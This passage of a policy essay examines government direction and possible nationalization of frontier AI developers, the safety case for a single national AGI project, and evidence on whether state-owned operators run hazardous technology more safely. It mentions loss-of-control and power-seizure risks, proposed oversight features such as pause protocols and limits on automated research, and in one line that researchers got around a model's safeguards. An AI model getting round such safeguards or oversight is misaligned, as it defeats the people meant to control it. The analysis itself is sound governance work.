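The mission mostly applies existing AI to scientific problems. Its platform gives researchers access to frontier models that companies have already trained. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil complained that people focus too much on the AI and forget that it is "AI for something — for science, for engineering".

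The clearest exception is Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific computing. Its developer, Arcee AI (2026), announced that it would find the computing power and train the model, while government laboratories would supply material, choose representative tasks and check the results. The state therefore decides much of what counts as success. Arcee is not a frontier developer, and the model's intended uses include modernizing old scientific software. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the Department of Energy wants to build a wider family of open models and plans to invite new contributions about every three months.

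Open weights would let the laboratories keep using a model even if the developer changed its terms or went out of business. That independence could also appeal to other agencies after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, in October 2026 to coordinate policy and recommend how to oversee AI. It doesn't direct research. Clayton wants companies to report incidents without "holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

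### National models in South Korea and China

South Korea's government has gone further in directing model training. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. It planned to spend about 530 billion won ($390 million) on support such as chips and data. The teams had to aim for at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry planned to review the teams every six months and drop the weakest.

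In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver's model used a component from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry decided the model was not independent enough. A month later the ministry added another team, Motif Technologies. The companies choose how to train their models, but the ministry can end their public support if they fall behind or use components it doesn't accept.

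The ministry directs this race and sets its deadlines. But the target is 95% of the performance of the best foreign models, which rises whenever OpenAI or Google releases a better one, so foreign companies still largely determine how fast the Korean teams must improve. The budget is also small by frontier standards. DeepSeek's first funding round raised about 19 times as much.

China tried a state-backed laboratory earlier, opening the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. In 2021 the academy unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because the model used only some of its parameters at a time, but the academy was then among China's leading model developers.

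The academy did not keep that position, and private companies now train China's best-known models. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao work, also co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who contributed to it, later founded Moonshot. The academy helped train the people who built China's leading AI companies, but it does not set those companies' schedules.

The US government still treated the academy as part of a Chinese state effort. In March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to it, citing China's military modernization. The academy called itself a private non-profit and rejected the decision.

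### Does direction change the goal?

The four tests give different answers for these programmes:

| Programme | Whose goal sets the pace? | Who pays? | Who decides? | How does a rival see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The government's | The government | The army, often on contractors' advice | The Soviet Union correctly saw a state programme |
| Genesis Mission | The government's for science projects, companies' for frontier models | Agencies, with companies donating products | Officials choose topics; developers control their own models | Unclear, though the order openly describes a race |
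| South Korea's models | The ministry's, but its target follows foreign companies | The government and the companies | Companies train; the ministry chooses who stays | No clear sign of a rival government reacting |
| Beijing Academy | Its own research goals and those of its state backers | Largely the state | The academy, under state influence | The United States restricted exports to it |

Government direction seems more likely than government funding to turn a commercial race into a race between states. A subsidized developer still has to consider whether its next model will be profitable, but a developer whose costs the government covers in full does not. DuPont had no profit to lose at Hanford, so poor returns could not have slowed its work. The race with Germany ended only because Germany lost, and the work didn't slow even then.

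Government direction of research creates an interstate race in AI only if the government aims to match or beat a rival's models and has enough control over model training to pursue that goal. NASA directed its contractors towards a working delivery service and accepted years of delay. A better fusion simulation might help the United States compete with China without making anyone train a frontier model sooner.

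Most current programmes don't meet that condition, because they operate alongside the frontier developers. Genesis uses these developers' models, but the developers could continue without its money. South Korea's programme directs model training, but its teams are trying to catch up with the frontier developers.

A secret programme could undermine this argument. Grogan (2026) claims in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a classified national-security track is permanently separating from commercial AI. The government could direct such a track in ways that outsiders never see. But the public evidence for a complete split is weak. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests that even secret work still depends on commercial models.

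Genesis could become more like a race if officials changed its goal. It already connects government laboratories, supercomputers and the leading AI companies, and the order that established it mentions "dramatic acceleration in AI development" as well as the use of AI. Funding would be a serious obstacle, since the $468 million in the Senate's draft is less than 1% of what investors put into Anthropic's share offering in November.

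## Nationalization and a single national project

A government that wanted to set the pace of frontier training, and not just apply existing models to science, could take over the developers. People use "nationalization" for at least three such plans, and only one necessarily makes the state an owner.

- Taking over one company: the state buys or seizes a single developer, while its competitors carry on as before.
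- Merging the frontier developers: all of the country's most advanced training moves into one project. The companies may stay in private hands and work on it as partners or contractors.
- Monopolizing computing power: the state reserves the best chips for its own project. Private companies keep their shareholders but can no longer train frontier models.

| Plan | Who owns the developers? | What happens to the race at home? | Where can unhappy researchers go? |
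|---|---|---|---|
| One company | The state owns one of them | It continues among the others | To a competitor |
| A merger | The state, private owners or both | It ends | Abroad, or out of frontier work |
| A computing monopoly | Private owners | It ends once the companies' existing chips are too weak | Abroad, or out of frontier work |

### Who has proposed it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. He called it "the Project" and expected the leading labs to join, perhaps as contractors or in a joint venture, which would be more like a merger than a purchase of shares. He thought that no start-up could protect systems this powerful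 from Chinese spies, and that they needed a military chain of command. He also argued that a secure American lead would leave time to make the technology safe.

Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. The proposal is closer to procurement on a huge scale than to a takeover, despite its name.

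Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft of a national AI law would have the Energy Department prepare options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) seems likely to emerge. The wording on nationalization comes from an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The draft would not give anyone the power to take over a company.

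In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization out of distrust of the companies' owners rather than fear of China. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that "oligarchs" should not control it while the public cannot see inside their labs. He attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. In his view, Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. He is right that outsiders know too little about the labs, but a secret government project could leave them knowing even less.

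President Trump rejected nationalization in his TIME interview but did not rule out government stakes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, opposed both ideas. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said in September, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Neither statement would bind a later president or prevent Trump from changing course after a crisis.

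### The limits on a president

A U.S. president who wanted to seize a developer would probably need authorization from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did not rely on any statute. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that he had no such power.

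Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case. He reasoned that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president defies Congress. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had, five years earlier, considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

The Defense Production Act would not solve this problem. The 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. An old section of the military draft law allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But it covers goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme, and a model that a company sells mainly to businesses does not fit that description well.

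Even a friendly purchase would need money from Congress, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no large unpaid grants that the government could turn into shares, as it did with Intel's. The Democrats won the midterm elections, so Trump would also need their votes.

A computing monopoly has a better chance under existing law. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and facilities essential to national defence. The president could use this power to reserve advanced chips for a government project, which might amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

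The Act also lets the president impose such controls on the civilian market only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. The best AI chips might qualify, but a court could object if the government didn't need the chips itself and only wanted to keep them from private developers.

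### The railway takeover of 1917

In 1916 Congress authorized the president to take over transport systems in wartime. President Wilson used that power in December 1917, after freight trains jammed the routes to the eastern ports. A new agency under Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the competing railways as one system. It pooled freight cars, cut duplicate passenger trains and kept most of the workforce.

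The shareholders kept their companies and received rent, so the government took temporary control of the railways but did not nationalize them. A law of March 1918 based the rent on each railway's average operating income over three earlier years. The government gave the railways back in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them.

The railway takeover is the closest American precedent for merging a whole industry, but AI developers would be harder to run this way. Rent based on past income would pay them little or nothing, since most of their value lies in expected future profits. A merged AI project would also have to keep inventing better models, whereas the railway agency ran an existing system.

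### What it would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and courts normally set this at market value. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). CoinGape reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The two valuations total $3.15 trillion, or about 45% of annual federal spending. If the government borrowed that amount at 4%, it would owe $126 billion a year in interest.

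OpenAI's figure is a target, and using its March valuation of $852 billion instead would lower the total to about $2.6 trillion. Neither total includes Google, Meta or xAI. Google's AI lab is part of a much larger company, so the government would have to buy the whole company or work out how to separate the lab from it.

A buyer would also take on Anthropic's nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, a figure from The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Simply adding that sum to the price would be wrong, because investors knew about the commitments when they valued the shares. But the government would have to pay for the computing or break the contracts. Amazon and Google, which are among the suppliers, would still own their data centres.

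Before nationalizing a developer, officials might be tempted to lower its price by restricting what it can sell. Courts generally ignore a fall in value that the planned takeover itself causes, but it would be hard to separate that fall from the effect of a genuine security order.

A government monopoly on computing could cost far less than nationalizing AI developers, because the government would not have to buy their shares. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. The owners demanded compensation, but in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. AI developers could argue that this ruling does not apply to a permanent ban in peacetime.

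### Would the researchers stay?

The state could own every share in a developer and still lose what makes it valuable if the researchers left, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab for several years. Labs have no fixed recipe for a better model and rely on the judgement of a few specialists. Much of that judgement is tacit knowledge, which they gained from experience and can't fully write down. Many of these specialists are already rich, and they can join a competitor at any time because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

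In jhallard's imagined scenario, the government forces a developer to remove restrictions from a model. Employees stop working late, three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors become nervous, so the government guarantees the company's computing contracts in exchange for board seats and classified work. Security clearances and paperwork then slow the company further. By the time the government has full control, the developer is no longer at the frontier.

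Some evidence suggests that researchers have this kind of power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. But Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Staff at the only developer with enough chips would have no such offer, at least within the United States. The argument is therefore stronger against taking over one company than against a merger or a computing monopoly.

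Compensation could make it easier for founders to leave, because a buyout would turn their shares into cash and remove their financial reason to stay. According to The Korea Times, Dario Amodei and six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, so a state project would probably have to pay its best researchers through contractors.

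Whether a takeover would end the United States' lead depends on how much the takeover slows the work. In early 2026 jhallard put the lead over Chinese labs at about seven months. If Chinese labs keep advancing at the speed American labs did before the takeover, an American project working at half that speed would lose the lead in 14 months. At 90% of that speed, it would keep the lead for almost six years.

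A merged project might go faster because it could pool the computing power of several companies. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, consider this possibility but also expect bureaucracy and a loss of innovation. Nobody has measured either effect. Researchers might accept government control in an emergency, as many Manhattan Project physicists did because they feared a German bomb.

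Staff will also have less power if AI systems take over more of the research. jhallard argues that a government can't easily manage 200 irreplaceable researchers but has long experience of managing defence contractors through a few executives. If so, a government that can wait will find a takeover easier later. This seriously weakens the argument that seized developers must fall behind, and jhallard acknowledges that it conflicts with the rest of the essay.

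### Why a full takeover may be unlikely

Convergence Analysis, the group that proposed the term soft nationalization, gave three main reasons in 2024 for doubting a full takeover. It expected officials to believe that America's lead comes from private competition and that a state monopoly would weaken that lead. It thought a takeover would create enormous legal and practical problems because the companies are large and their AI labs are tied into the rest of their business. It also thought the government could meet its security needs with milder measures.

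The practical problems have grown because Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, as the giant companies the group had in mind already were. The milder measures have also worked quickly. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported Trump's claim in September 2026 that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The June order to Anthropic gives that claim some support.

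But the US government has so far restricted access to models, not their training. If officials came to see training itself as the danger, their current tools would be of little use. They could still try licensing large training runs before resorting to a takeover. Licensing would require a new law, but not the $3 trillion that a takeover would cost.

### The safety argument for one project

The best safety argument for a single project has three premises:

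1. Merging the developers ends the race between them.
2. The project can then spend the country's lead over its rivals on caution.
3. One project can guard its models better than several companies can.

#### Ending the race at home

A merger would end the domestic race if no other American company could still train frontier models, but a rival state might respond by speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger could reduce racing among Western developers, but they are unsure about its effect on China. If the merger made the American lead much larger, China might see less point in racing, or it might start a crash programme of its own.

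The simplest formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives the risk of disaster before and after a merger. Suppose five American developers race one Chinese developer, with an enmity of 0.25 between all of them and μ = 1. Each chooses a safety level of 1/(0.25 × 6), or about 0.67, so the risk of disaster is about 33%. Merging the American developers leaves two teams, and the risk falls to zero if enmity stays the same. But if enmity rises to 1 because the race is now between two governments, the risk becomes 50%. The merger increases the risk if it raises enmity above 0.75.

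*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes a broader objection to racing for superintelligence. A government would race if it expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, but a rival state that expected the same would have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. Racing would also leave less time to ensure that people could control the system, and whoever controlled it might become too powerful for democracy to restrain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would do better to hold back if each could trust the other to do so. Both their argument and the case for a Manhattan Project are weaker if advanced AI brings only gradual military gains.

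A common rule for all American developers could also end the domestic race without merging them. In Gan's example of three labs, such a rule greatly reduced the risk. A rule is harder to enforce than a merger, because each company could try to cheat. But it does less damage if officials are wrong about which approach to AI is safest.

#### Spending the lead on caution

Merging the developers could give them more time to be careful even if it did not increase the national lead. According to jhallard, the top American labs overtake each other within weeks. A company that stopped for three months to fix a safety problem could therefore fall behind a domestic competitor. A merged project with a seven-month lead over China could stop for three months and still be four months ahead.

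Seven months is not much time, though, and officials could easily misjudge it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) leaves open how to measure the American lead. A secret foreign project would make the lead even harder to measure, and leaders who feared that one existed might not dare to stop at all.

The government would also have to want to be careful. After Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. A project run by leaders with these views would probably use its lead to get further ahead. Other leaders might choose differently, but an election could change who controls a project that lasts several years.

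#### Guarding the models

The security premise is the most convincing of the three. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), no developer in 2024 had security good enough to reliably keep out even criminal gangs or dishonest employees. A single project would have fewer buildings and networks to protect than five companies.

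But the government could give several companies the same protection it would give a single national project. This might cost more than protecting one project, though probably far less than buying the companies. A merged project could also employ as many people as the separate labs did, so there might be just as many potential spies. Strict security did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project, and a spy who succeeded in a merged AI project would give a rival the best work of the whole industry at once.

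### Power without competitors

A single project would remove many of the outside checks on AI. Anthropic could resist the Pentagon because it was a private company with other customers and could go to court. If the government had owned the only frontier developer, the Pentagon could have removed the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons with an internal order, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement.

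Competitors also find each other's mistakes. For example, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Employees who think their company is reckless can leave and start another one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A state monopoly would have to replace these checks with its own inspectors, who would ultimately answer to the same government.

This is the main reason Forethought, the research group that published Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, tentatively concludes that a merger would be bad. The group calls this conclusion a guess and considers the overall effect very unclear. It thinks researchers should work on making either arrangement safer rather than trying to bring about a single project. This advice is sensible because the safeguards that would make a state project less dangerous take years to build, and Congress is unlikely to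 design them well in a crisis.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more firmly opposed. They rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and low-risk only for misuse. They rate today's lighter regulation as high-risk for misuse and loss of control, but only medium-risk for war and lasting authoritarian rule.

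These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour an international halt to frontier development. They also list seven challenges that a project would have to overcome, from keeping its lead to avoiding war and a seizure of power. If it had a 90% chance of overcoming each one, independently of the others, its chance of overcoming all seven would be about 48%. The same calculation would make many ambitious plans look unlikely to succeed, including an international halt.

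### Rebuilding the checks

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should merge the developers. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how to make such a project less dangerous, and proposes seven features:

- Information escalation: technical staff report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
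- Pause protocols: work stops if a risk crosses an agreed threshold, and both staff and leaders can call an emergency halt.
- Board oversight: technical experts can approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model.
- Audit and risk monitoring: people who don't manage the risks estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division: specialists follow rivals' progress and plan for crises, including stolen weights and a power grab within the project.
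- A verification project: engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- An automated research plan: the board sets limits on what AI systems may do in the project's own research.

She suggests modeling emergency reports on CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also remain anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

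The board matters most, because faster warnings are useless if nobody is willing to act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding legal authority, which would make it harder for a president to ignore. But a president who appointed its members, or could dismiss them, might still get the answer he wanted. The interviews are a good source of ideas, but they can't show how the features would work under pressure from a rival.

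Belfield proposes sharing control with other countries. In his plan, the United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies and train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment if it worked, bring in the remaining developers and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Countries and companies would join partly to get advanced chips. He argues that this would be more legitimate, safer and less threatening than a project run by a single country or by large technology companies.

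A project run by several governments would be harder for one president to control, which addresses part of the worry about concentrated power. But those governments could be slow to agree on a pause, and China might find an American-led alliance at least as threatening as the United States alone. The June 2026 order, which cut off allies along with everyone else, suggests Washington would find it hard to share its best models.

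Part of Belfield's case has also weakened since 2024. He expected frontier models to become too expensive for almost every company to train, which would give companies a reason to join a public project. Anthropic has since raised over $107 billion in its share offering and a related private sale. As long as investors will provide such sums, developers don't need a government partner to fund them.

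### Four tests for a takeover

If the US government took over Anthropic alone, the race could stay largely commercial. OpenAI and Google would still compete for customers, and a state-owned Anthropic might do the same to recover its cost. The government would decide when to release Anthropic's models, but its competitors' releases would still put pressure on that decision. Other governments would probably see the company as part of the American state from the first day.

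A merged national project would meet all four tests for an interstate race if the government funded it to stay ahead of China. Officials would set its pace, pay for work that investors would not, and decide what to train and release. A rival would be right to treat it as an arm of the government. Any remaining private investors could slow the project by withdrawing, but the government could replace their money.

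A government computing monopoly would have almost the same result while leaving the companies in private hands. Investors would have no reason to fund frontier training that the law made impossible, so the government would have to pay for it. The government could also use the monopoly to stop frontier training altogether, which would leave no American developer in the race. No other plan gives officials such direct power to speed up or slow down development.

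The government might find it hard to give up control once the original reason for it had gone, whichever plan it chose. Wilson took over the railways to win a war that ended less than 11 months later, and the government kept them for another 15 months.

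## Whether state-owned operators take fewer safety risks

A government that took over a developer would have to run a dangerous technology itself, not just regulate others who do. There are two opposing predictions about how careful it would be.

Optimists predict that a public owner, with no shareholders to satisfy, will take harm to everyone into account, as the more responsible state did in the careful-or-fast illustration. It should then pay for precautions that a profit-seeking owner would skip.

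The pessimistic prediction is that state-owned plants take more safety risks, because their managers have to ask politicians for the money to pay for precautions. If they skip a precaution, a regulator can fine them, but the fine only moves public money from one account to another. The state may also regulate itself, and it can use secrecy to hide its failures.

### Pollution and drinking water

The best direct comparison of public and private operators comes from US environmental law, which applies to both. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) covers 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18%) under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities (about 89%) under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Its statistical models controlled for earlier violations, local incomes, state and year, among other factors.

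| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious, often persistent breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
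| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. A public water utility had about 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or one extra violation every 50 years. The gap in testing and reporting was larger, at about one extra failure every five or six years. Missed tests matter because a utility that doesn't test its water can't know whether the water is safe.

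Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by how easily each kind of operator can cover the cost of compliance. A private utility can usually pass this cost on to its customers, whereas a public manager needs political support to raise prices or taxes. Regulators also have less power over public agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency can threaten to close a company, but it could not realistically close the US Navy.

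The study can't prove that public ownership causes violations, because public agencies may run the plants and hospitals that are hardest to run well. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, not just power plants and hospitals, public owners still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

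An earlier study of drinking water, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008), found little difference between public and private systems when other factors were equal. Konisky and Teodoro dispute this and think the earlier results mostly agree with theirs after allowing for differences in method. Even on Wallsten and Kosec's reading, public owners were no more careful than private ones, so neither study supports the prediction that state-owned operators take fewer safety risks.

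### Nuclear reactors under market pressure

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI than drinking water, because its worst accidents are rare and very damaging. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed with utilities, before and after the sales and transfers.

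Hausman's study tests the effect of incentives, not of public ownership, because investors owned both the utilities that sold the reactors and the companies that bought them. The sales changed how the owners made money. Regulators had let the utilities charge customers for their costs, which may have included some of the cost of a shutdown. The new owners lost electricity sales whenever a reactor was off.

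Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), which contains an earlier version of the study, estimates that the sales reduced unplanned power changes by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. Workers' average radiation exposure fell by 18%. The estimates for accidents and enforcement are imprecise because such events are rare, but they make even a moderate increase unlikely. The reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, so the better safety figures did not come from running them less.

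Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The claim that market pressure made reactors safer is therefore weak. But Lei and Tsai also did not report that it made reactors more dangerous, which many people had feared.

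In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warned that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. She also stressed that her explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might lose little by ignoring a fault until it caused an accident. An owner who expected a plant to close soon would also have less reason to pay for repairs.

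### The weapons plants

The US government chose not to have an outside regulator for its nuclear weapons plants. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the plants, set their production targets and oversaw their safety, while private contractors ran them. The army had built one of the plants, Hanford, during the wartime emergency, but this arrangement continued after the emergency ended.

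In December 1949, three months after the United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test, workers at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air. The air force wanted to practise detecting plutonium production from a distance so that it could detect Soviet production. Workers normally let used fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it, but for this experiment they dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. This released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131, hundreds of times as much as the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released in 1979. People living nearby did not learn about the experiment until 1986.

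A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits would have had no reason to run this experiment. The state ran it because of a rival, and did not have to defend the decision because the experiment was secret.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. It had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. After the second, independent scientists found plutonium in soil outside the plant. Most of it had come from leaking drums of waste, not the fires, and the AEC had not told the plant's neighbours.

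The Energy Department, which took over the plants in 1977, argued that federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to them. In 1984 a federal court ruled that it did. In 1989, agents from the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats. The plant's contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine, but prosecutors charged nobody at the department.

Also in 1992, the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the department itself for past violations at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity. Congress changed the hazardous-waste law that year to allow such fines.

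It is impossible to say how much of this record comes from public ownership, because there were no privately owned weapons plants for comparison. Many of the plants were also old, and scientists in the 1940s knew less about radiation. But secrecy and self-regulation clearly delayed the discovery of problems. The government now expects the clean-up of Hanford alone to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

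### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. These duties could conflict, because a strict safety ruling could make the AEC look unsuccessful at promoting the industry.

The AEC tried to solve the problem internally. In 1961 it gave promotion and regulation to separate officials, and in 1963 it moved the regulators to a different building. But both sides still answered to the same five commissioners. Critics became more suspicious during public hearings that began in 1972, where some AEC staff and laboratory engineers questioned the emergency cooling systems in reactors the agency was licensing. The AEC asked Congress for a legal separation in 1973.

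Congress also had a reason unrelated to safety. After the 1973 oil crisis, it wanted to combine the government's scattered energy research in one agency. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the act gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC (2014) credits the separation of "the regulator from the promoter" with making oversight credible, though it is hardly a neutral source on its own creation.

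The split covered civilian power plants but not the weapons plants, which went to the research agency. That agency continued to oversee both their safety and their production. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the Energy Department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems at its weapons reactors. Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, 14 years after the split. The board can inspect the plants and publish recommendations, but the energy secretary can reject them.

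### The decision to launch Challenger

NASA owned and operated the space shuttle, and a private company, Morton Thiokol, built its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers warned that cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. The company advised NASA not to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

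NASA managers challenged the advice, and two witnesses recalled one of them saying he was "appalled" by it. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the engineering vice president to put on his management hat. Thiokol then told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. A booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

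Thiokol, a private company, was at first more cautious about launching Challenger than NASA, a public agency. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

The pressure to launch came from NASA's own schedule, not from a rival state. NASA had promised 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990, but nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. According to the Presidential Commission, commitments to customers made managers reluctant to delay, and the goal of frequent flights left fewer resources for each one. Evidently, a public operator can put itself under heavy schedule pressure even without shareholders.

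The people with the final say did not know about Thiokol's objections over the O-rings. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that nobody had told them. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The disaster therefore doesn't show that NASA's leaders were willing to take this risk. A state that cares a great deal about avoiding accidents can still have one if warnings don't reach the people who decide.

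NASA's safety staff should have passed on the warning, but nobody invited them to the discussion. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the official who oversaw shuttle hardware development. The Presidential Commission found that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had one employee spending a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spending a tenth.

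The evidence had been building for two years. Engineers had found only one damaged or leaking O-ring in these joints in the first nine flights, but more than half of the next 16 flights, including Challenger's last, had damage or leaks. NASA had also formally restricted launches because of damage to O-rings in another booster joint. The manager who imposed the restriction waived it six times in a row, and his superiors did not know it existed.

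The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance. Each flight that survived a fault made the fault seem more acceptable. NASA created a separate safety office after the disaster, as the commission recommended. But the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in 2003 after foam damaged its wing. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes the same culture behind both accidents. NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

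### Testing the overseer explanation

These cases suggest that having an overseer independent of the operator matters more for safety than who owns the plant. An overseer is independent if the people who set the production targets can't dismiss it, cut its budget or keep information from it. It also needs the power to stop the work.

| Case | Owner | Who checked safety | Could they stop the work? | What happened |
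|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plants before 1988 | State | Mostly the agency that set production targets | Yes, at the cost of its own targets | Serious contamination, which secrecy helped to hide |
| Challenger | State | NASA staff under the managers they checked | Not in practice | Seven deaths |
| Tennessee Valley Authority reactors, 1985 | State | The NRC | Yes | Reactors shut for years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Investors | The NRC | Yes | Partial meltdown |
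| Reactors sold to competing companies | Investors | The NRC | Yes | No clear decline in safety |
| Public water utilities | Mostly local governments | The EPA and the states | They could order changes, but closing a city's water supply is unrealistic | Slightly more violations than private utilities |

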